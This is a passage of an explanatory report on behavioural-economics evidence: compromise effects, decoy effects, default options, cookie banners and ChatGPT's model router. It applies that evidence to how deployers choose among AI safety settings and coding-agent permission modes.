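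This is evidence against a large effect, but not necessarily against a modest one. The analysis predicted whether people chose the target option from everything on the menu, so it appears to have measured that option's share of all choices, which can stay the same even when the option gains on its rival. Studies that compare a two-option menu with a three-option menu, as this one did, also tend to find weaker effects.

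Peng and colleagues did find a compromise effect among people who took longer to choose. The effect became statistically significant for people more than 0.61 standard deviations above average on a measure based on response times, or roughly the slowest quarter if the measure is normally distributed. They interpret slow responses as a sign of attention. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

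Slow responses could also be a sign of difficulty. In Simonson's think-aloud study, people who chose the middle option talked for longer and more often said the decision was hard. Response times cannot show whether paying attention makes people favor the middle option or whether people who are torn take longer and then settle for it. If attention causes the effect, it should be small among deployers who click through a menu of safety settings quickly and larger among those who study it. If difficulty causes it, it should be largest among deployers who do not know how to weigh harm against usefulness, however long they spend.

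### AI subscription plans

The closest test on AI products, in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, concerns price and advertising. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla recruited 306 Americans online and excluded one who failed a comprehension check. Participants imagined that ChatGPT was introducing new plans and picked the one they preferred. One group chose between a free plan and a subscription, while the other could also choose a plan with adverts.

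| | Free | Adverts | Subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | None | None | $20 a month |
| Adverts | None | At regular intervals | None |
| AI model | Older, limited capabilities | Latest, full capabilities | Latest, full capabilities |
| High-priority searches | None | Limited | Unlimited |
| Share on two-plan menu (80 people) | 66.3% | – | 33.7% |
| Share on three-plan menu (225 people) | 18.2% | 70.2% | 11.6% |

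The plan with adverts was also the most popular among people who already paid for an AI service. Of the 33 who saw it, 54.5% chose it and 39.4% chose the subscription. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla conclude that the experiment confirms the compromise effect.

The design cannot show a compromise effect, because that requires offering the same option on both menus, once at the end and once in the middle. The plan with adverts was only on the larger menu, so there is no earlier share to compare with its 70.2%. People also had an obvious reason to like it, because it offered the latest model for free. A high share for the middle permission mode in a coding agent such as Claude Code would raise the same doubt.

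The plan may not have been a middle option. Its position between the other two on the screen made it look like a compromise, but it cost the same as the free plan, had the same model as the subscription and was the only one of the three with adverts.

Among people who chose one of the two original plans, 66% chose the free plan when the menu had two plans and 61% when it had three, a difference well within what chance could produce. The new plan apparently drew people from both in proportion to their original shares, as it would if there were no menu effect.

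A follow-up experiment with 302 people added a fourth plan, which cost $10 a month and had fewer adverts. Participants rated how desirable they found each plan. The free plan with adverts averaged 51.6, and the $10 plan averaged 35.1, the lowest of the four. The gap was wider among people who did not already pay for an AI service, at 54.5 to 33.9. Both plans were between the other free plan and the full subscription, so position alone cannot explain why people liked one so much more than the other.

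## Does adding an inferior option help the one that beats it?

Adding an inferior option to a menu can raise the share of people who choose the option that beats it. This is the decoy effect, which many researchers call the attraction effect. It appears more often in experiments that describe products with numbers than in those that use words or pictures, but some numerical experiments find no effect. Two field experiments with real customers provide little evidence for it.

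### The original experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto were the first to demonstrate the effect, in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). One of their examples was beer, for which *The Decoy Effect for Passwords* (Seitz, 2016) gives the following figures.

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | $1.50 | 50 |
| Target | $2.50 | 70 |
| Decoy | $3.00 | 60 |

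The target is cheaper and better than the decoy, while the competitor is cheaper but worse. When the menu had only the competitor and the target, people generally preferred the competitor. Adding the decoy moved them toward the target. The Decision Lab's *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice* reports the same pattern in every product category the researchers tested except lottery tickets.

The result violated regularity, because a new option raised the share of an existing one. It also contradicted the similarity hypothesis, which predicts that a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. The decoy beer resembled the target, so it should have reduced the target's share most.

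### Decoys among safety settings

Patchy, the hypothetical variant that scores 70 on helpfulness and 80 on harmlessness, is a decoy of the same kind. Its target is Balanced (75 and 85) and its competitor is Open (90 and 70).

A decoy can also favor the permissive option. Suppose the provider adds a variant that scores 85 on helpfulness and 65 on harmlessness. Open scores higher on both, but Balanced is less helpful than the new variant, so Open becomes the target.

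Providers can create such menus by accident when they leave an outdated model in a picker. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, Claude Mythos 5 refused more malicious requests and completed more permitted ones than the older Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 also refused more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 but completed fewer permitted ones. On these two measures, Sonnet 4.6 would be the decoy in a picker with all three models, with Mythos 5 as the target and Sonnet 5 as the competitor. If Sonnet 4.6 costs less than Mythos 5, however, it has an advantage over the target and is no longer a decoy.

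An option can also look inferior when it isn't. Seitz points to the location settings in 2016 versions of Android, which offered "High accuracy", "Battery saving" and "Device only". The menu listed the benefits of the first two, both of which required users to share anonymous location data with Google. It had no information on accuracy or battery use for "Device only". By Seitz's rough estimate, that mode was as accurate as "High accuracy" and used less battery, but people without technical knowledge may have seen it as the worst of the three.

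### Why a decoy might work

One explanation is that people judge a difference by how large it is relative to the range of scores on the menu. When the menu has only Balanced and Open, Balanced's 15-point disadvantage in helpfulness covers the whole range. Adding Patchy widens that range to 20 points, so the same disadvantage covers only three quarters of it. Patchy's harmlessness score of 80 lies between the other two, so the range for harmlessness stays at 15 points and Balanced's advantage looks as large as before.

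Making the decoy worse does not consistently strengthen the effect, according to *No evidence of attraction effect among recommended options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2022). It should do so if stretching the range fully explained the effect, because a worse decoy stretches the range further.

Another possibility is that the decoy gives people a reason for their choice. Someone who cannot decide between caution and usefulness can still see that Balanced is better than Patchy. Simonson proposed this explanation, and his work on the compromise effect also emphasized reasons.

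A third explanation concerns attention. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which people compare options in pairs and give more weight to comparisons between similar options. The target and the decoy are similar, and the target wins that comparison. If this is right, anything that makes the two harder to compare should weaken the effect.

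### The replication dispute

In 2014, two papers questioned whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. Frederick, Lee and Baskin found it in four of five tests that described the options with numbers. They found it only twice in tests that used pictures, verbal descriptions or direct experience, such as tasting a drink, according to Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*. In one test, people saw pictures of apples and oranges, with a moldy apple or a bruised orange as the decoy. Adding the decoy did not make people more likely to choose the better fruit of the same kind.

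Yang and Lynn ran 91 tests of whether adding an inferior option helps the one that beats it. Kato and colleagues report that the effect was significant in 24% of the 37 tests that used only numbers and in 4% of the 54 that used images or words. The 4% rate is not far above what chance would produce.

Huber, Payne and Puto argued in a reply the same year that a decoy can work only if people notice that the target beats it and do not already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor. Rafai and colleagues emphasize the same two conditions in their review of the research. They also cite the argument that online shops resemble the laboratory more than physical shops do, because online shops often reduce quality to a numerical rating.

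This defense is reasonable, but if the effect needs a visible comparison and an undecided customer, many real menus won't produce it.

Hasan and colleagues then tested how much the display matters, in a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted their plan before they collected the data. They recruited 2,293 Americans, of whom 1,996 chose among three options for a product, such as three laptops, apartments or paper towels. Each set had a target, a competitor and a decoy. The researchers varied the order of the options, the layout, and whether the attributes appeared as numbers or bar charts, for 24 combinations in all.

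If decoys had no effect, the target would get 50% of the choices that went to either it or the competitor, because each product was the target in some sets and the competitor in others. Its share averaged about 60% and was significantly above 50% in 23 of the 24 combinations. In the other, it was 54.4%.

| Order of the options | Target's share relative to the competitor |
|---|---|
| Decoy, target, competitor | 66.1% |
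| Competitor, target, decoy | 61.2% |
| Target, decoy, competitor | 60.9% |
| Competitor, decoy, target | 60.0% |
| Decoy, competitor, target | 57.2% |
| Target, competitor, decoy | 56.1% |

The effect was weakest in the two orders that put the competitor between the target and the decoy, as the attention explanation predicts. It was somewhat stronger with numbers (62.3%) than with bar charts (58.2%).

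An average of 60% means that moving the decoy from one option to the other shifted their relative shares by about 20 percentage points. Adding a decoy to a two-option menu should shift them less, perhaps half as much.

The result shows that the effect is robust in this kind of experiment and occurs even when attributes are not presented as bare numbers. The result does not settle the dispute, because a bar chart still shows each attribute exactly. Hasan and colleagues did not test photographs or verbal descriptions, where the critics had found the effect weakest.

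The effect was also weaker for laptops, apartments and cars (about 58%) than for highlighters and paper towels (about 64%). The laptops, apartments and cars had ratings on a common ten-point scale, while the highlighters and paper towels had different units for each attribute, such as grams and milliliters. A common scale lets people compare one attribute with another, which may distract them from comparing the target with the decoy. The two groups also differed in other ways, including price. Still, a provider that rates both helpfulness and harmlessness out of 100 may weaken any decoy on its menu.

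### Real customers

Rafai and colleagues ran their experiment on a flight-comparison website in 2019. The site normally highlighted two flights above its search results, the cheapest and the fastest. For some users, it also highlighted a third flight that was worse than one of these on both price and duration, but worse than the other on at most one of the two. The main analysis covered 146,851 searches by 44,255 users.

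The decoy made no detectable difference. With or without it, about 17% of users selected a flight and about 5% selected the cheapest or the fastest. When the site highlighted a decoy, about 2% of users chose the flight it was meant to help and about 2% chose the other highlighted flight (p = 0.79). The researchers also divided the searches into 12 subgroups and found a significant effect in one, searches made more than 28 days before departure. One significant result in 12 tests could easily be chance.

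This is good evidence against a large effect on that website, but the decoy was weaker than in laboratory experiments. It was already in the full list of results, so the experiment only made it more prominent, as a provider would by moving an old model from a submenu to the top of its picker. The flights also differed in airline and departure time, which gave some people a reason to prefer the supposedly inferior flight.

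Kato and colleagues studied pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. They emailed 7,584 creators, chosen at random from 8,578 who offered two plans, and suggested adding a decoy, which was a more expensive plan with no extra benefits. Among the creators in the final analysis, 4.4% of those who got the email added a decoy, compared with 0.9% of those who did not.

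The estimated effect on sales was positive but just short of statistical significance overall (p = 0.054). When creators were ranked by their earlier sales, the effect was significant for the middle half (p = 0.005) but not for the top or bottom quarter.

The estimated size of the effect is unreliable. Kato and colleagues report that decoys raised sales by about 5.7% in the middle group, but this figure comes from a coefficient of 5.75 on the natural logarithm of sales. Taken literally, that coefficient means sales rose more than 300-fold, which is not believable. Too few creators followed the suggestion for the experiment to measure the effect precisely.

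The cause is also uncertain. Sales in the middle group rose because creators gained more subscribers, whereas a decoy should mainly move people from the cheap plan to the target. A separate analysis of new subscribers found higher spending on the two original plans in this group, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Some fans may also want to pay more to support an artist, in which case the expensive plan is not inferior. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that decoys work on real customers.

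### Choosing with a chatbot's help

People increasingly ask AI models for advice, which could help them notice a decoy or make it more effective. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organization that applies psychology to public policy, tested this with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Participants imagined choosing a magazine subscription, with online access for $59 or print and online access for $125. Half also saw a decoy, print alone for $125.

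Without AI, adding the decoy did not increase the share of people who chose the target. The share choosing the cheap option fell by about 10 percentage points, from 78%. Since the target did not gain, those people must have chosen the decoy. Some may have wanted a print magazine and not noticed that the target included online access for free.

In another group, which had to consult a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash before answering, the decoy reduced the cheap plan's share by about 30 percentage points. BIT's own trials suggest a reason. With the decoy present, the chatbot could correctly identify it but still recommend the target, because the target was clearly better than the decoy. Without the decoy, the chatbot could warn that the expensive plan was there to make the cheap one look attractive, which pushed people toward the cheap plan.

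In the chatbot group, 70% of participants finished, compared with 94% of those without AI. BIT cautions that this dropout could have exaggerated or even reversed some of its results. If the finding holds, though, a deployer who asks a chatbot to compare safety settings may be more swayed by a decoy than one who reads the menu alone, especially since language models can show decoy effects themselves.

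### Choices that affect other people

Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested decoys in dilemmas where other people's welfare was at stake, unlike in the experiments on beer, flights and magazines.

In the first ethical experiment, 51 students chose among rescue plans after a disaster. One plan had a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and another had a 30% chance of saving 33. A third plan, the decoy, had either a 40% chance of saving 22 people, which is worse than the first plan, or a 25% chance of saving 33, which is worse than the second. Each student faced the dilemma twice, once with each decoy.

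Most students chose the same plan both times. Hao and Lewis counted how many of those who switched had chosen whichever plan beat the decoy. Without a decoy effect, about half should have done so. In this experiment, 84% did when the decoy was worse than that plan on one attribute, and 76% did when it was worse on both. For similar choices between monetary gambles, made by a different group of students, the figures were 66% and 57%.

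Two larger experiments, with 475 and 456 Americans, used a wider range of dilemmas. The table shows the percentage of switches that followed the decoy. Where there are two figures, the first is for decoys worse on one attribute and the second for decoys worse on both.

| Dilemma | Tradeoff | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering an emergency drug | Speed against pollution | 68 / 52 | 89 / 85 |
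| Unavoidable car accident | Type of injury against its probability | 79 | 62 |
| Rescue plan | Lives saved against chance of success | 59 / 61 | 70 / 51 |
| Releasing a prisoner | Motive for the crime against risk of reoffending | 63 / 71 | 54 / 52 |
| Releasing a prisoner | Motive for the crime against age of the victim | 54 | 61 |
| Buying a laptop | Price against treatment of workers | 43 / 40 | 93 / 88 |
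| Buying boots | Price against treatment of workers | 24 / 28 | 82 / 88 |

The drug delivery choice is probably the closest to a safety setting, because it trades usefulness against harm to third parties. Decoys influenced it strongly in the third experiment and less strongly in the second.

These percentages can make the effect look larger than it is, because they leave out everyone who chose consistently. In the third experiment, about 80% of the pairs of choices were consistent. Roughly 10% followed the decoy and 5% went against it, so moving the decoy shifted the overall shares by only about 5 percentage points. The second experiment had more switching, but when the decoy was worse on both attributes, as Patchy is, 23% of pairs followed it and 23% went against it.

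The results for laptops and boots changed completely after Hao and Lewis widened the price differences. In the second experiment, the options had been unevenly matched, and participants may have ignored the small price differences and focused on how the companies treated their workers. A decoy seems to have little effect when one option is already the clear favorite.

Some decoys failed because people did not see them as inferior. Hao and Lewis dropped a dilemma about which disaster survivor to rescue after more than 40% of participants chose the supposed decoy. Other participants may have ranked motives in their own way, for example by thinking it more forgivable to rob someone for a sick parent than for a sick child. They could then prefer the intended decoy to the intended target.

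In the third experiment, Hao and Lewis also told some participants what a dominated option is and that some of the dilemmas would contain one. This made no detectable difference.

### Passwords

Choosing a password resembles choosing a safety setting in another way, because in both cases people give up convenience for protection. Seitz recruited 180 people through a German university's mailing list and asked which generated password they would accept on each of 12 websites, for a total of 2,160 choices. One group saw two passwords and the other saw three.

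| Password | Example | Strength rating |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | BlueHouseNewStigma | Good |
| Target | Blue.House.New.Stigma? | Very good |
| Decoy | MirRorCloTHaTteNtioNCaBLe169# | Very good |

The decoy had the same rating as the target but was much harder to type and remember. Participants without the decoy chose the target on an average of 7.0 of the 12 sites, and those with it chose the target on 7.4, which was not a significant difference. But the average for the competitor was 5.0 sites without the decoy and only 2.9 with it. The target's share relative to the competitor therefore rose from 59% to 72%, which is evidence of a decoy effect. The target's absolute share hardly changed, so the result is not evidence of a violation of regularity.

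Seitz found a significant effect on four of the 12 sites. It was largest on Amazon and on Ribbl, an unfamiliar site, where the target's share of all choices rose from about 41% to 59%. These were the only sites where the target had spaces between its words, and the only two where most people who weren't shown the decoy preferred the competitor. The decoy may have had more influence there because more people would otherwise have chosen the competitor.

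The survey did not require anyone to use the password they picked. *Influencing Self-Selected Passwords Through Suggestions and the Decoy Effect* (Seitz, von Zezschwitz and colleagues, 2016) followed it with a more realistic experiment, in which 83 people created a password for an imagined email account. Some saw a suggested password of four words that was strong (the target), some saw one that was shorter and more complicated but easier to crack (the decoy), some saw both, and the rest saw neither. The competitor was the password that people had thought of themselves.

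Only nine of the 65 people who saw suggestions accepted one. Of the 20 who saw both the four-word suggestion and the decoy, three accepted a suggestion, and one of those three chose the decoy. People who saw only the four-word suggestion created significantly stronger passwords than those who saw no suggestions, often without accepting it, but people who saw both did not. The groups were small, but the experiment gives no reason to think that the decoy helped.

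Seitz and colleagues suggest that the ratings confused people because the decoy looked more complicated than the target but had a lower strength rating. Patchy could cause similar confusion. It refuses more legitimate requests than Balanced, and a deployer who takes frequent refusals as a sign of safety would not see that Balanced is better on both counts.

### When a decoy should work on a safety menu

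A decoy is most likely to work when a new customer compares models that have numerical scores and similar prices, with no obvious favorite among them. If a provider listed Patchy, Balanced and Open in that order, with their scores, Balanced should gain share relative to Open. The results for laptops, apartments and cars, which were also rated on a common scale, suggest a shift of perhaps 8 percentage points in relative share. Hao and Lewis's third experiment suggests the shift could be smaller for choices about harm to others.

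A decoy is much less likely to work in Google's filter menu. Off is in effect a decoy for Block none, since only Block none returns safety ratings. But the labels do not show this difference, so a deployer who has not read Google's Firebase guide cannot tell that Block none is better. Off is also the default for recent Gemini models on Google's API, which could easily affect the choice more than any comparison between options.

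Existing customers should be harder to influence than new ones. A deployer who has already built a product on Open is much like someone who has already thought of a password. Adding Patchy to the menu gives that deployer no new reason to switch.

Decoys should also fail where deployers disagree about what counts as better. A model that readily discusses sex is more helpful for a health service but less suitable for a children's game, so an option that one deployer considers plainly inferior may be the best on the menu for the other.

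## How strongly does a preselected option hold?

Making an option the default usually raises the share of people who end up with it. In experiments with a yes-or-no choice, the average difference was 27 percentage points. But the results vary widely, some defaults have backfired, and publication bias may have inflated the average. In a real product, the effect also depends heavily on how many people look at the menu.

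### Why people keep the default

People may keep a default because it saves effort, because they take it as a recommendation, or because they judge losses relative to it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls these mechanisms ease, endorsement and endowment.

How strongly a preselected option holds depends partly on how much work it takes to switch. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarized statement. Changing an AI safety setting usually takes less work than getting a statement notarized, but a deployer on Google's Gemini API still has to learn about the filters and choose a threshold for each category.

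A default works better as a recommendation when people trust whoever chose it. People often assume that the menu's designer chose a default that suits them, and Google encourages this assumption by telling developers that its default settings fit most uses. A deployer has less reason to follow the default if they suspect that the provider turned the filters off to make its models look more helpful.

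Endowment relies on loss aversion, which Simonson and Tversky also used to explain the compromise effect. Suppose a deployer values helpfulness and harmlessness equally but counts every lost point double. Open is 15 points more helpful than Balanced and 15 points less harmless. Switching from Balanced to Open scores 15 − (2 × 15) = −15, and switching from Open to Balanced scores the same, so the deployer keeps whichever setting is the default. The deployer would switch from Balanced to Open only if they valued helpfulness more than twice as much as harmlessness.

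### The average effect and its variation

Jachimowicz and colleagues collected experiments that compared opt-out choices, where an option applied unless people declined it, with opt-in choices, where it applied only if they asked for it. They found 58 results from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants in total.

On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. The statistic d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, researchers can calculate it from percentages:

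d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ is the share of people who take the option when it is the default, and p₂ is the share who take it when it is not. By this formula, a d of 0.68 corresponds to a rise from 50% to 81%, or from 10% to 38%. Across the 38 results for yes-or-no choices, the average rise was 27.24 percentage points.

An experiment needs a group with no default to show which of two defaults moves people away from what they would choose unprompted. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes an earlier experiment on organ donation that included such a group. There, 82% of people agreed to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose. Nearly all of the 40-point gap between the two defaults therefore came from the default of not donating.

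Of the 58 results in the meta-analysis, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. White and colleagues give an example of a reversal, in which 52% of parents accepted a vaccine for their sons when vaccination was the default, compared with 75% when it was not. Chance explains only about 2% of the variation between the 58 results.

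To explain the rest, Jachimowicz and colleagues compared the features of the studies. They also had two trained coders judge how strongly each default was likely to trigger each mechanism.

| Feature | Estimated change in d | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice about buying a product or service | +0.89 | Yes |
| Choice about the environment | −0.60 | Yes |
| Endorsement (per point on a scale from 0 to 2) | +0.32 | Yes |
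| Endowment (present or absent) | +0.31 | Yes |
| Ease (per point on a scale from 0 to 2) | −0.05 | No |

The results for endowment and the environment fell just short of significance in a second analysis that accounted for correlation between results from the same study. Even with all these features included, most of the variation comes from unexplained differences between the studies, so a provider cannot use the table to predict how strongly a particular safety default will hold.

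Effort may still matter despite the result for ease. Few of the experiments deliberately made it harder or easier to switch, so the meta-analysis had little chance of detecting a difference. In real products, the effort of switching varies much more, from clicking a visible button to adding a line of code that a deployer has to find in the documentation.

*Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, suggests that defaults are weaker for environmental choices because people have stronger views about them. It contrasts these choices with choosing a search engine, which most people care little about. Google has paid Mozilla and Apple billions of dollars to be the default in their browsers. *The Nudging Effect of Default Options* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also found weaker effects for environmental and health choices than for choices about money.

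If this explanation is right, deployers who have given little thought to harm should be the most likely to keep a safety default. The developer of a recipe app may accept any filter level, while a company that makes an app for children probably has firm requirements and will look for a setting that meets them.

### How much publication bias matters

Researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked, so published results can exaggerate an effect. This has led to a dispute about nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option available. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 440 results and found an average effect of d = 0.43. They reported moderate publication bias but did not correct their headline figure for it.

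Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got an average effect of 0.04, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.14. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) used three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08.

Neither reanalysis estimated the effect of defaults separately. The closest figure is for nudges that change the structure of a decision, a category that includes defaults. Maier and colleagues' correction reduced the average effect for this category from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.43. The data were about as consistent with an average effect of zero as with a real effect. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the average effect was 0.23 and the evidence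 favored a real effect by about three to one.

The table shows these estimates as percentages, calculated with the formula above for an option that half of people would choose if it were not the default.

| Estimate | d | Share after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues | 0.68 | 81% |
| Structural nudges, uncorrected | 0.58 | 77% |
| Structural nudges, corrected, most precise results only | 0.23 | 61% |
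| Structural nudges, corrected, all results | 0.12 | 56% |

Defaults may be stronger than other structural nudges. Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their general skepticism, but they cite the 2019 meta-analysis rather than a new estimate. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) reports an average effect of 0.58 across 14 results on defaults, but the interval runs from 0.17 to 1.00, so the effect could be much smaller.

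Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their data for publication bias. One method estimated that eight results were missing, all with unusually *large* effects, and adding them raised the average effect to 0.80. The researchers suggest that people may not bother to publish replications of an effect that everyone expects. This is possible, but such checks are unreliable when results vary this much, and the researchers also advise caution.

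There is also good reason not to read too much into an average near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the corrections assume a symmetrical spread of true effects. If many published effects are small and positive, a symmetrical model implies that a similar number of negative effects went unpublished. The data cannot distinguish this from a situation in which most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire.

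On this evidence, defaults probably do influence choices, but 27 points is too optimistic as a forecast for a new safety menu.

### The effect of time

White and colleagues tested whether defaults work better when people are in a hurry. Participants earned an extra ten cents and then chose whether to give it to charity. The default was donating for some and keeping the money for others. Some had two seconds to decide, while others had as long as they liked.

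The largest experiment was preregistered and involved 637 Americans. Among those with unlimited time, 66% donated when donating was the default and 64% when it was not, a difference that chance could easily explain. White and colleagues then combined all their experiments, including pilots, which had 2,359 participants in total. The table shows the estimated donation rates.

| Time to decide | Donating is the default | Keeping the money is the default | Difference |
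|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
| Longer, usually unlimited | 61% | 51% | 10 points |

Some of the 45-point difference may come from people who ran out of time before clicking and so got the default, even if they had decided against it. In the largest experiment, the default had more influence on people who did not know about the two-second limit than on those who did. This fits that explanation, although White and colleagues suggest that people who knew about the limit may have deliberately resisted the default.

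Earlier studies found that decision time made no difference, but they compared slower decisions. In one, quick choosers took about 20 seconds and slow ones about a minute. The extra influence of a default may therefore disappear within the first few seconds. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on emotion and decision-making, concludes that people's susceptibility to nudges depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately.

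For a safety menu, the 10-point difference is probably the better guide to how the default affects people who open the menu and read the options, but it is little help in estimating the effect on people who never open it. Suppose 60% of deployers never open the menu, and the default shifts the choices of the other 40% by 10 points. Changing the default from Open to Strict would then raise Strict's share by 64 points, 60 of them from deployers who never saw the menu.

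### Cookie banners

Cookie banners ask visitors whether a website may store data that can be used to track them. Researchers can use these banners to observe the choices people make while busy with something else. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited 563 Americans to install a browser extension that displayed its own banners. Each time a participant reached a new site, the extension showed one of six designs at random and, where technically possible, applied the participant's choice to the site.

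Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The neutral design had buttons to open settings, accept all cookies or reject all cookies, and participants could also close the banner without choosing. Two other designs removed either the accept or the reject button, so people who wanted the missing option had to go through the settings menu. The remaining three changed the order or color of the buttons.

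The table shows the results for the week of normal browsing. The first row gives the percentage of banners, and the others give the change in percentage points.

| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral design | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| Reject button hidden | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| Accept button hidden | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| Accept button at the top | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
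| Accept button at the top, others gray | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Reject button at the top | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |

Hiding an option had a much larger effect than changing its position or color. On the assigned websites, hiding the reject button reduced the rejection rate by 17.8 percentage points, from 24%. The extra click took only about four seconds, but it deterred most of the people who would otherwise have rejected. Moving an AI provider's strictest safety level to an "advanced" page could therefore greatly reduce the number of people who choose it.

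When the accept button was missing, most of the people who gave up on accepting closed the banner instead of switching to the option that was still easy to choose, so the default applied to them.

Participants closed the neutral banner 22% of the time during normal browsing, compared with 8% on the assigned websites. Researchers who ask people to concentrate on a choice may therefore underestimate how often people keep the default.

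Many participants also misunderstood what closing the banner did. In a survey at the end, 52.2% thought it rejected cookies, 21.7% thought it accepted them, and the rest were unsure. Most American websites treat closing the banner as acceptance. If people closed it to protect themselves, they accepted the cookies they meant to reject. A deployer could make a similar mistake by assuming that leaving the Gemini API's filter settings unchanged keeps the filters on.

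#### Estimated benefits

Farronato and colleagues used their experiment to build a statistical model of people's preferences and estimate how well off users would be under different policies. The model divides people into acceptors, who like sharing data; rejectors, who strongly dislike it; and discerners, who lean toward accepting but are more willing to customize. The researchers converted the results into dollars by valuing people's time according to their income. The experiment itself did not vary what happened when people closed the banner.

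The table gives the estimated benefit per person per week. Only the differences between policies are meaningful, because the model cannot determine the absolute level.

| Policy | Average | Acceptors (45%) | Rejectors (18%) | Discerners (37%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject button hidden, closing accepts (usual US design) | $2.03 | $2.69 | −$2.63 | $3.43 |
| Neutral banner, closing rejects (EU norm) | $2.58 | $2.66 | $0.91 | $3.28 |
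| Neutral banner, closing accepts | $2.65 | $2.92 | −$0.12 | $3.63 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts, and everyone knows it | $2.89 | $3.10 | $0.60 | $3.73 |
| Browser accepts on every site | $5.81 | $6.94 | $0.37 | $7.01 |
| Browser rejects on every site | $4.98 | $4.76 | $5.03 | $5.24 |
| User makes one choice for every site | $6.63 | $6.94 | $5.03 | $7.01 |

With a neutral banner, changing the default from rejecting to accepting raises the average benefit by only 7 cents a week. The average is small because it combines gains of 26 cents for acceptors and 35 cents for discerners with a loss of $1.03 for rejectors, who are a minority.

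Letting people make a single choice that applies to all sites is worth $3.74 a week more than the best banner, mainly because it saves time. Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner. The single choice would remain better unless people could respond to a banner in less than about 0.64 seconds. In the final survey, 62.4% of participants said they would prefer a tool like this to choosing site by site.

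These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that the annoyance of a banner is proportional to the time it takes. One passage describing the model also swaps the share of people who thought closing the banner meant accepting with the share who thought it meant rejecting. If the calculations contain the same error, the comparisons that depend on people's beliefs could be wrong.

The model also leaves out any effect of one person's choice on others. This is a reasonable simplification for comparing banners, but it would be a serious omission for AI safety settings.

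### ChatGPT's model router

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, had to pick it from a menu. That month, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the share of people who used a reasoning model each day had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, saw this as a sign that few people had used the old menu to switch from the standard model, GPT-4o.

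The low starting figures are consistent with a strong default. Even among paying Plus users, 93% did not use a reasoning model on a typical day. But some of them may have known about the menu and preferred quick answers, or used a reasoning model only once or twice a week.

The increase is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. GPT-5 was a new model, and many people may have been trying it out. OpenAI also changed how much each plan could use reasoning models. Most importantly, the router chose the model for the user. In an experiment on defaults, people see a preselected option and can keep or change it, but some of ChatGPT's new reasoning users may not have known they had a choice. The 17-point rise among Plus users is therefore not an estimate of the default effect.

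In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its $5 plan, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the fast model GPT-5.2 Instant became the default, and users who wanted a reasoning model had to select it themselves again. If use of reasoning models among free users fell back below 1%, that would strengthen the case that the default mattered, since the underlying models changed less than they had in August. The Decoder gives no figure for use after the change.

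A person familiar with the decision said that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Reasoning models also cost OpenAI more to run. OpenAI said that free users preferred the standard experience. Whatever the main reason, people who dislike a default can leave the product instead of changing the setting. A provider that made a very strict safety level the default could also lose users if they found that it refused too much.

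The router mainly traded speed against quality, so it is only indirect evidence about safety settings. The change to Claude Code's default permission mode is a closer comparison. The router's one safety function was to send messages from users who showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. Free users lost this protection when OpenAI removed the router, although OpenAI says GPT-5.2 Instant performs better on safety tests than earlier models.

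## How have users chosen among permission modes for coding agents?

Many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have avoided its strict default. The agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and until August 2026 it normally asked the user to approve each of these actions. By that summer, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that asked for almost no approvals. Anthropic then made a more automatic mode the default.

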